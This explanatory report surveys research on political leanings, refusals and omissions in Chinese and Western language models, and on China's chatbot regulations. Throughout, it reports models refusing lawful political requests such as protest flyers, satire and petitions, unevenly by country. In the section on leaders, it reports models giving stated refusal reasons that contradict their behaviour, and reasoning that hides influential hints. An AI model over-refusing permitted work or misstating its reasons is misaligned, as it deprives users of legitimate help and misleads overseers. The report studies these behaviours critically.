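The title of the paper by Buyl and colleagues claims more than the data can support, since they never measured the views of anyone who built a model. They measured the models' leanings and found that these resemble what people commonly believe about the companies and their countries. Some results don't fit those beliefs well. For example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which few people would have predicted from the companies' reputations.

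A model's "creators" could mean a company's staff or its whole country, and country of origin includes at least training data, staff, market and law. For example, Buyl and colleagues suggest that YandexGPT may reflect Russian texts more strongly because they make up a larger share of its training data.

Only the influence of staff would clearly count as "creators' ideology". An engineer in Beijing who privately admires Jimmy Lai could still build a model that criticises him, because of the available training text or the law. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that these influences are hard to separate and that they did not try to identify causes. They still argue that the differences between regions point to design choices as well as to differences between the languages' texts. That is plausible, but they count the selection of training text as a design choice, and a company might select mostly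 Russian text simply because its customers speak Russian.

Models from one country can differ widely even under the same law. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by a think tank in Bratislava, describes asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers in which official Chinese positions displaced the country in question was:

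| Model | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Someone who tested only GLM-5 in English might conclude that its country of origin hardly mattered. CEIAS asked each question once, had Claude score the answers, and accessed the models through a service whose providers may add their own instructions, so some of the differences may not come from the models.

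The language of the question can also determine whether the developer's country has a visible effect. Mistral's chat model, for example, favoured France only when asked in French. The evidence supports a more modest version of this report's title, that models from different regions lean in different directions, often in line with their region's dominant politics. The size of the effect depends on the language and the subject.

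#### Whether neutrality is possible

Buyl and colleagues don't regard these differences as faults. They draw on philosophers such as Michel Foucault and Chantal Mouffe to argue that each culture defines neutrality in its own way, so no model can be neutral for everyone. Buyl's co-author Tijl De Bie believes neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). A model can present several viewpoints, but it must still choose what to emphasise. De Bie compares AI companies to the press, which democracies keep free instead of requiring it to be neutral. In *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?*, he therefore prefers rules against monopolies to rules about what models may express.

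The argument about perfect neutrality is convincing, but it doesn't follow that all models are equally slanted. Nobody can define a perfectly fair newspaper, yet readers can tell that one is unfair if it leaves out a massacre. Some standards work without a universal definition of neutrality, such as factual accuracy or Stray and colleagues' test of equal approval from both sides.

The comparison with the press also has a weakness, because newspaper readers usually know which way their paper leans and can buy another. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that people who use the same chatbot in different languages can't see one another's answers, so they can't object to a difference or switch products because of it. More competition would not solve this if every company's model changed its position with the language. Consistency between languages is a more modest goal than neutrality, and researchers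 can measure it without deciding which answer is right. It isn't always desirable, since an article on public transport may reasonably discuss different institutions in Portuguese than in Chinese, but it is harder to justify a model that praises Jimmy Lai in one language and condemns him in another.

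## Refusals required by law

A model can also avoid taking a position on Jimmy Lai by refusing to answer. That may be the safest choice for a company in China, because Chinese rules restrict what its chatbot may tell the public about politics. Researchers can compare these written rules with what the models refuse. But models seldom give a reason for a refusal, and companies everywhere also refuse requests that no law forbids.

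### Forms of not answering

Chatbots fail to answer in several ways, and the form gives a clue to where in the system the failure arose:

| Form | What the user sees | Where it probably arises |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | A notice that the service has blocked the request | A separate filter |
| Stock phrase | The same prepared sentence after many different questions | A separate filter |
| Deletion | An invitation to change the subject, after which the conversation disappears | The company's app |
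| Open refusal | An apology whose wording varies | Fine-tuning or the system prompt |
| Deflection | Advice to use official channels, or heavily qualified help | Fine-tuning or the system prompt |
| Omission | A fluent answer without a key fact | Training text, fine-tuning or the system prompt |
| False answer | A confident statement that is wrong | Gaps in the training text, or fine-tuning |

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls error messages, stock phrases and open refusals "hard censorship" and omissions "soft censorship". It uses these terms even if nobody meant to hide anything, because outsiders can rarely establish intent.

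Researchers look for repeated wording to work out where a refusal comes from. A filter sends the same text every time, while a language model chooses its words partly at random, so an identical refusal to many different questions probably came from a filter. It could also have come from the model, which can learn a fixed sentence from the example answers it was trained on. The wording also can't show whether a refusal comes from fine-tuning or a system prompt, since the model composes the text in both cases.

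Reaching the same model in different ways gives firmer evidence of a filter. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test on companies' annual reports in which Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 questions as "high risk" through one connection and none through another. Both connections led to the same company's servers, so the model itself is unlikely to be the cause. Only 18 refusals of this kind remained in the final data, out of 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models. Fifteen of them came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The questions were purely financial, so the speech probably triggered the refusals.

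Other refusals are part of the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found DeepSeek's R1 avoided politically charged questions in more than one language. Models trained on R1's outputs did the same. A filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain that, so these models presumably learned to avoid such questions from R1's answers.

Models can also learn avoidance from their training text. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which even Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in traditional Chinese. An American company has little reason to write such a rule, so the models more likely learned it from censored text, much as scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to the government.

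### Refusals and omissions in 14 models

Noels and colleagues reused the descriptions of political figures that Buyl and colleagues had collected in late 2024. They kept 2,371 people with a direct role in politics, such as politicians, diplomats, activists and soldiers. They also kept 14 of the larger models: nine from the United States, France and Israel, three from China and two from Russia. Google's Gemini appears twice, once with nearly all its safety filters off and once with the default settings. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. The researchers set aside another 8.8% as unreliable because they didn't match the person's Wikipedia page.

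Both Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia and had very high refusal rates in Russian, with some refusals given as stock phrases. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about others. But Gemini, with its default filters, also refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Companies may therefore be most careful about politics in their home countries, whether or not the law requires it. The law also doesn't produce uniform behaviour, since Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures.

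The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. The count included replies that the model had no information about the person, and some of those may have been true.

To find omissions, the researchers had another model check each description against lists of international crimes, human rights and UN development goals. If at least 80% of the models that described a person mentioned, say, an accusation of war crimes, the method counted its absence from the other descriptions as an omission. If fewer than 80% mentioned it, the method recorded no omission.

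Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit more than the other models. They also wrote the shortest descriptions, averaging about 1,000 to 1,150 tokens, compared with 1,700 to 2,900 for the others, so brevity may explain much of the difference. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them, and few models had high rates of both refusal and omission. Some companies may therefore prefer a tactful answer to a refusal, but the evidence is thin. For accusations of crimes in English, enough models agreed about only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models were also Western, which Noels and colleagues say may exaggerate the omissions of the rest.

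### China's rules for chatbots

China controls chatbots much as it controls websites. The government sets the limits and companies enforce them, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the rules for AI as an extension of the older system for websites.

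In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, according to the Library of Congress article *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023).

Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires these services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Its less political clauses require companies to respect people's privacy and reputation, and to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable.

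Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before release. According to the CAC, 238 services completed this filing in 2024. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

The CAC continues to supervise companies' training text and filters after their models are released. It ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025, and Pan and Xu quote its report on the results. According to the report, Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for crawling the web, and other companies had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic text.

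#### The national standard

The Measures don't specify how a company can demonstrate that its chatbot complies. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, fills in the details and has been in force since 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting its service approved. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), and doubts that companies in such a competitive industry will follow the stricter parts.

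The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subverting state power and harming the national image, as well as terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, individual rights such as privacy, and wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

The standard's limits on training data apply to whole sources, such as a web domain. A company must check a random sample of a source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the 31 risks. It must repeat the check after collection, then filter everything it keeps. At least 96% of items must be acceptable in a manual check of at least 4,000, and at least 98% in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data. A foreign newspaper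 that often criticises the Communist Party could easily exceed the 5% limit, and the company could then collect none of its articles, including its football reports. Companies that need text from outside mainland China (including text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan) must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard gives no ratio.

Companies also have to build banks of test questions and draw random samples from them:

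| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers should contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 sampled permitted ones. The forbidden questions cover risks related to socialist core values and discrimination, with at least 20 questions for each risk. The permitted ones must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and subjects such as gender and health. Companies must update both question banks every month. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it every week, and suspend users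 who repeatedly enter prohibited content.

A chatbot would therefore fail if it refused every question about Chinese politics or if it answered all of them frankly. To pass, it has to answer questions about the political system without harming the national image. This probably encourages approved answers and omissions at least as much as refusals, so the rules could have a large effect even on a model that rarely refuses. The standard specifies the size and subjects of the question banks but doesn't include any questions, so each company has to judge what the regulator would object to. This may be one reason Chinese models differ so much from one another.

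#### The government's reasons

Article 1 of the Measures, in Digital Policy Alert's translation, says they aim to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. The introduction to the standard says the technology has brought convenience but also many new security risks, so minimum requirements are urgently needed.

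Much of the standard serves these aims in ways that other governments would recognise. It requires consent for the use of personal data, lets parents limit the time children spend on a service, and obliges companies to handle complaints. The political clauses are much harder to justify as protection for citizens, because they put harm to the nation's image in the same category as threats to its security. They can also conflict with the Measures' accuracy requirement, for example if a company is afraid to give an accurate answer about an imprisoned dissident.

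### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions, nearly all in the form "Please tell me about …". They took the subjects from three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Each model got every question in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time, although the researchers couldn't complete all 100 with Baidu's Ernie Bot. Seven of the models date from 2023, and the researchers tested the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025.

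Responses were measured for refusal, length in characters, and complete inaccuracy. A response counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable", a rule that agreed with human judgment over 90% of the time. A response was "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of the correct answer. For the journalist Gao Yu, for instance, an answer had to include both her profession and her arrest.

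These are the results for questions in Chinese, with lengths from Pan and Xu's supplement. Ranges come from runs at different temperatures:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average characters, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 337 |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 21–23% | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 244–251 |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 447 |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | 2.8% | not measured | 328 |
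| GPT-4 | 2% | 10–11% | 382–390 |
| Llama 2 | 1.3% | not measured | 318 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6–7% | 513–518 |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 8% | 965–998 |

Even ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, refused more than three times as often as any American one. BaiChuan refused most often on questions about democratic movements, then ethnic issues and protests, and rarely on historical events, leaders and policies. The order of topics was similar for the other Chinese models. Some refusals had no obvious connection to politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a rock inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

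Answer length is much weaker evidence. With refusals included, the Chinese models' answers were generally shorter, and BaiChuan's averaged just 172 characters, but refusals are naturally short. After refusals were removed, the Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average than the American models', mainly because GPT-4o's were so long. ChatGLM's answers were longer than those of GPT-4 or either version of Llama 2.

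Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were clearly less accurate than the American models. BaiChuan looks as accurate as GPT-4o, but it answered far fewer questions. If the percentages are shares of all responses, including refusals, BaiChuan was completely wrong on about a fifth of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek on about a third.

Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccurate answer. Some disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as one. Others left out the main point. One answer on internet censorship stressed that the government manages the internet lawfully and didn't mention the Great Firewall. The rest were made up, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. An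 invention like that doesn't show that anyone wanted to hide the truth, because a model trained on little text about Liu might make the same error.

#### Whether the law is the cause

Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from censored Chinese text. To test this, Pan and Xu also asked all the models except Ernie Bot the same questions in English. The models refused somewhat less in English, so the text probably contributes. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Chinese text could still contribute to refusals in English, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another.

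User preferences, general caution and weaker technology are unlikely to explain most of the Chinese models' refusals, because each should affect harmless questions too. The researchers had marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often than the full set, and their answers were about as long as those of the American models other than GPT-4o.

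However, the less sensitive questions don't show whether refusals come from the law or from the training text. Pan and Xu chose them partly by checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on the subject. The government allows people to discuss subjects that pass this check, so there is also plenty of Chinese text about them for a model to learn from. A model that refused only when it had been trained on little text about a subject would show the same pattern. The English questions are better evidence on this point.

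A third comparison is between models released before and after the Measures took effect. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before, and it refused 10% of the time, while the three later Chinese models refused 32 to 60%. The American models showed little change over the same period. This is what one would expect if the Measures mattered, but it depends on a single earlier model, whose academic origins may also have made it less restrictive. Chinese developers also had reasons to be careful before 2023. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* traces the restrictions on AI back to a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 provisions on online content.

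Pan and Xu write that their study, being observational, does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They still consider compliance with the rules a likely and important factor, and their comparisons support this explanation better than any single alternative. The best test would compare versions of one model, with the same pretraining, that a company prepared for users inside and outside mainland China. If only the domestic version refused, neither the training text nor the company's general caution could explain the difference.

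### Newer Chinese models

Later studies show that Chinese models' refusals are concentrated on a few subjects that are sensitive in China. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models on a broad range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, less than GPT-4.1 (3.9%) but more than GPT-5 (1.2%). In English it most often refused questions about free speech and liberalism in China, and in Chinese, questions about persecuted intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. The 36% refusal rate that Pan and Xu measured for DeepSeek came from a list of questions chosen for their sensitivity, so it is a poor guide to everyday use.

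Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, compared sensitive and ordinary subjects directly. They asked models to write social media posts promoting 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Each claim came in four differently worded requests, all in English. This is how often some of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact:

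| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also fell by 18 points, so some of the decline may come from caution about contentious claims in general. Such caution can't account for drops of 55 to 78 points. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests to Kimi about China, over a third of the cases in which Kimi failed to write the post.

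GLM 5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, behaved much like the Western models. But the test was only in English, and CEIAS found that official Chinese positions dominated far more of GLM-5's answers in Mandarin than in English. A company may restrict its model more in the language of the public that the regulator cares about most.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that language had a similar effect when it measured agreement with Communist Party talking points instead of refusals. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Khanna (2026), a US congressman, complained in an August letter that such official results on Chinese models were no longer being published.

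#### The same request in different countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, provide the clearest evidence of which political activities newer models refuse. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and tested them on four Chinese models: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the cities and the name of the government.

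In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in other countries and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution wouldn't explain this difference. American models also refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in other countries, so some of the caution about China isn't specific to Chinese companies.

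The requests also varied in whether they asked for help to organise people or only to express an opinion, and in whether they supported or opposed the government. The Chinese models refused:

| Request | Expressing an opinion | Organising people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% | 54% |
| Opposes the government | 42% | 66% |

Refusals rose more when a request involved organising people than when it opposed the government, and the models refused over half the requests to organise people even in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors similarly left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. However, the models also refused 42% of the requests that involved only criticism, more than that pattern would predict.

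The models refuse this broadly even though they can usually tell criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests in Chinese instead of helping with them, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi recognised purely critical requests as such 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies refuse too much because they risk punishment for a forbidden answer but lose little by declining. The national standard's 5% limit on wrong refusals should discourage this, but it applies to a bank of questions that each company assembles itself.

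When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had almost the same effect as in English, but the gap in refusals between China and other places shrank by 42 points. The models also deflected 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English, by giving heavily qualified answers or referring the user to the authorities. Counting these deflections as refusals widened the gap again, though not to its size in English.

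Liu and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused any of this, and their broader comparison of Chinese and American models did not show that the Chinese ones were especially strict about politics. They matched harmful political requests with non-political ones of similar severity and found that the gap between the two groups of models was 18 points larger for the political requests. With only four models in each group, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.24), and it vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

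## Refusals that no law requires

The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused some political requests set in China but none set in other countries, although no regulator required these refusals. The models may have learned a taboo from their training text, as the inheritance argument would predict, but a cautious developer could also produce the same behaviour.

### Flyers and poems about ten governments

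The most direct study of such refusals is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026. The Board is a group of outside experts, funded by Meta through a trust, who rule on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts. Its researchers ran the tests in March 2026. They compared five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each place they picked four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

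Of the seven requests about each target, two asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical poem. Three asked yes-or-no questions about whether the target is doing a good job, whether there are good reasons to support it, and whether there are good reasons to protest against it. The last two asked for a theoretical justification of violence against the target and a satirical poem depicting such violence. Ten models from six companies received every request five times, which makes 7 × 4 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 14,000 attempts. Technical faults spoiled 476 of them, leaving 13,524 responses.

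The researchers sent their prompts in English from an internet address in Australia. They reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the services' safety filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. They also counted evasions, such as a "satirical" poem with no criticism in it, as refusals. A classifier sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample.

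For the flyers and poems, the models refused 34% of requests about the five countries that enforce such laws and 14% of requests about the others. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Countries that enforce such laws | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
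| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The averages imply that the remaining two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 65% and 45%. They would therefore account for more than half of all refusals about the freer countries. Each model's percentage is based on only 40 different requests, repeated five times.

Four of the five countries that enforce such laws had the highest refusal rates. Taiwan came fifth, just ahead of the remaining country with such laws. Only 2 of the 252 ways of dividing the ranking between the two groups would separate them this well or better, so this result would be unlikely if the laws were unrelated to the refusals. But the researchers took one group from countries that the American organisation Freedom House rates "not free" and the other from countries it rates "free", so the groups also differ in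 their reputation and in the danger to protesters.

The high refusal rate for Taiwan was most pronounced in the two Claude models. Taiwan is a democracy that protects free speech, so neither its laws nor danger to local protesters can explain the rate. China claims the island, and the models may have learned to treat anything about Taiwan's politics as sensitive.

### Rules for some leaders only

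The flyers about named leaders show how uneven the refusals were. The table gives the number of refusals in five attempts:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
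| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, US | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, UK | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Erdogan, it said that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote every flyer requested against Trump and King Charles. Eight of the ten models sometimes said that they could not target political leaders, but all eight targeted them on other occasions.

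A model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of why it refused. It produces the explanation the same way it produces the rest of the answer, by generating likely text, and "I don't create material about political leaders" is likely to follow "I can't help with that". *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) cites research on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint in the question had influenced the answer, these models mentioned the hint less than half the time. The companies have not offered a better explanation. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply.

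### Requests that showed no gap

The models refused 41% of requests for an opinion, both for countries that enforce speech laws and for the others. They refused 92% of requests involving violence for the first group and 94% for the second. Because the models refused nearly all of these requests, a gap would have been hard to see. Only Grok 4 Fast, which refused fewer of them than most models, showed a meaningful difference (89% against 61%).

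The opinions themselves did differ. The models were more likely to say people should support the freer governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the repressive ones. Llama 4 Maverick did both. It never recommended supporting a repressive government, and its reasoning mentioned human rights in nearly every case. Yet it said there was no good reason to protest against some leaders or institutions in each of those five countries. The models that answered most often influenced these totals most, and Claude Opus 4 had little influence because it hardly answered at all.

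### Why the models refused

The Board could not determine the causes, since its researchers saw only the models' outputs. One of its members, Nicolas Suzor, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models are "somehow reflecting" the speech restrictions of repressive countries. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to connect criticism with danger. English articles about the Thai king often mention people who went to prison for insulting him. The journalists may well have been objecting to the law, but a model could learn only that criticism of the king leads to trouble. Censorship could also have this effect by leaving too little criticism for a model to learn from, but that is unlikely in English, in which journalists and exiles regularly criticise Xi Jinping and Mohammed bin Salman.

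Caution about harm to the user fits more of the details. Nearly every model that refused anything refused flyers more often than poems, and handing out a flyer is riskier than asking for a poem. When models said there was no good reason to protest against a repressive government, "risk" appeared in their reasoning in 133 of 232 cases (57%), compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for the other governments. Llama 4 Maverick's opinions also make more sense as caution than as loyalty to governments it wouldn't support.

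The Board stresses that the requests came from Australia, where such flyers are legal. But a model normally sees only the text of a conversation, and the system prompt in this study didn't give the user's location. Somebody who wants a flyer against the Saudi government could easily be in Saudi Arabia. Caution about the user's safety explains less well why Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdogan, since Turkey also punishes people for such criticism. A bare "I can't help with that" also does little to protect people, because it doesn't tell them what the danger is.

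A general rule against political material would explain refusals that don't depend on the country, such as GPT-5.2's. It can't create a gap between countries if the model applies it consistently. A vaguer rule against inflammatory material could, because English text is full of jokes about Trump and King Charles, and a model trained on it may treat those jokes as less inflammatory than jokes about other countries' leaders.

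Developers might also have trained their models to respect local law. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, for almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings. All six companies tell their users not to break local laws, but a condition of use doesn't show that anyone trained the models to enforce Thai law on a user in Australia. The flyers against Erdogan also count against this explanation, as does Grok 4 Fast, which refused no flyers or poems even though its developer sets the same condition. Of the four explanations, this one has the least support, and a mixture of learned associations and general caution has the most.

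### Differences between models trained on similar text

The companies don't publish their training data, but their models probably learned from many of the same English web pages. If so, the text alone can't explain why some models refused none of the requests about the countries that enforce speech laws and others refused more than half. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and generation, but only Pro refused any of these requests. Other kinds of request produce similar differences. When Jalal-Kamali gave six models the same 100 mildly questionable requests, Llama 3.3 rejected the premise of 77 and Qwen3.7-Max the premise of 25.

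A model that never refuses may still have learned which subjects are sensitive. Post-training may set how sensitive a subject must be before the model refuses. If so, a model with a high enough threshold would write every flyer even if it had learned that the Thai king is a more sensitive subject than the British one. Grok 4 Fast might be such a model, since it refused no flyers but distinguished between the two groups of countries when the request involved violence.

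Odds make it easier to separate the two. If a model refuses a share *p* of requests, its odds of refusing are *p*/(1 − *p*). Assume that sensitivity and the threshold simply add to or subtract from the logarithm of the odds. Moving the threshold then changes both groups' odds by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same:

odds ratio = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ is the refusal rate for the countries that enforce speech laws and *p*₂ the rate for the others. For Claude Sonnet 4 this is (0.59/0.41)/(0.16/0.84), or about 7.6. For DeepSeek-V3 it is about 7.2. Claude's gap is much larger in percentage points (43 against 28), but on this measure the two models distinguish between the countries about equally, and Claude is simply quicker to refuse.

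GPT-5.2 refused often enough for a gap to show, but its ratio is 1.06, so there was almost none. This is better evidence that a developer can prevent the gap than the results from the two models that never refused. An American and a Chinese model have similar ratios, which suggests that they learned the same associations from shared text, although companies also copy one another's training methods.

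A model may learn from its training text which subjects seem dangerous, but its developer determines whether it refuses to discuss them, and can change that quickly. In the English test by Quelle and colleagues, the newer Claude Opus 5 wrote posts critical of China more often than posts about uncontroversial facts. That task was different, so the result doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the gap, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2026 results for Claude Sonnet 4 apply to current models.

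### Manners, taboos and political topics

The form of a refusal may also follow a culture's manners. For *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and other government bodies tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using requests involving crime, privacy and copyright, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. English refusals tended to begin with "I cannot do". In Farsi the models often explained first and refused later, or offered a legal alternative without saying no. Asked about creating malware, one model called it unethical in English but gave only general information about software development in Farsi. The Farsi evaluators suggest that the training text may reflect a culture in which an outright refusal seems impolite. The Cantonese evaluators saw similar indirect refusals.

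Poor command of the language could have the same effect. The models' Farsi was sometimes incoherent, one answered in English 35% of the time, and a model that only partly understood a question about malware might also reply with general facts about software. Only one person assessed the Farsi answers. The testers list French among the languages that avoid direct refusals, yet a French refusal they quote begins directly with "I cannot provide legal advice". The finding still matters for counting refusals, because the model judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of an answer. An automatic comparison would therefore make the models look more compliant in Farsi than they were.

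American disputes over school library books offer a way to test whether AI models follow taboos that no law imposes on the companies that make them. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half the books had been challenged, meaning that someone had formally asked an American school or library to restrict them. The other half came from similar periods and genres but had no recorded challenge. The models refused in only 30 of 40,800 answers (0.07%). They warned about things such as "mature content" in 44.6% of answers about the challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. This gap was 8.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, in between.

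This could mean that Chinese models have picked up American taboos from English text. But the researchers estimate that about 65% of the challenged books had sexual content, compared with 5% of the others, so accurate descriptions of them would also include more warnings. Some of the gap also came from the questions. It was 19 points when models were asked why a book had been challenged, and under 3 points when they were asked to summarize the plot.

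Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate political censorship from ordinary safety. They wrote 3,600 prompts based on tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries, and on questions sensitive in China that they adapted to other countries. These prompts made the sensitive intent explicit, and seven models refused between 20% and 63% of them. The researchers then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked only whether the model could answer questions about them. They classed any refusal of this second question as censorship, since naming a topic does no harm. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37% to 7%, and that of a model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell from 26% to 12%. Most of these two models' refusals therefore depended on the request rather than on the topic alone.

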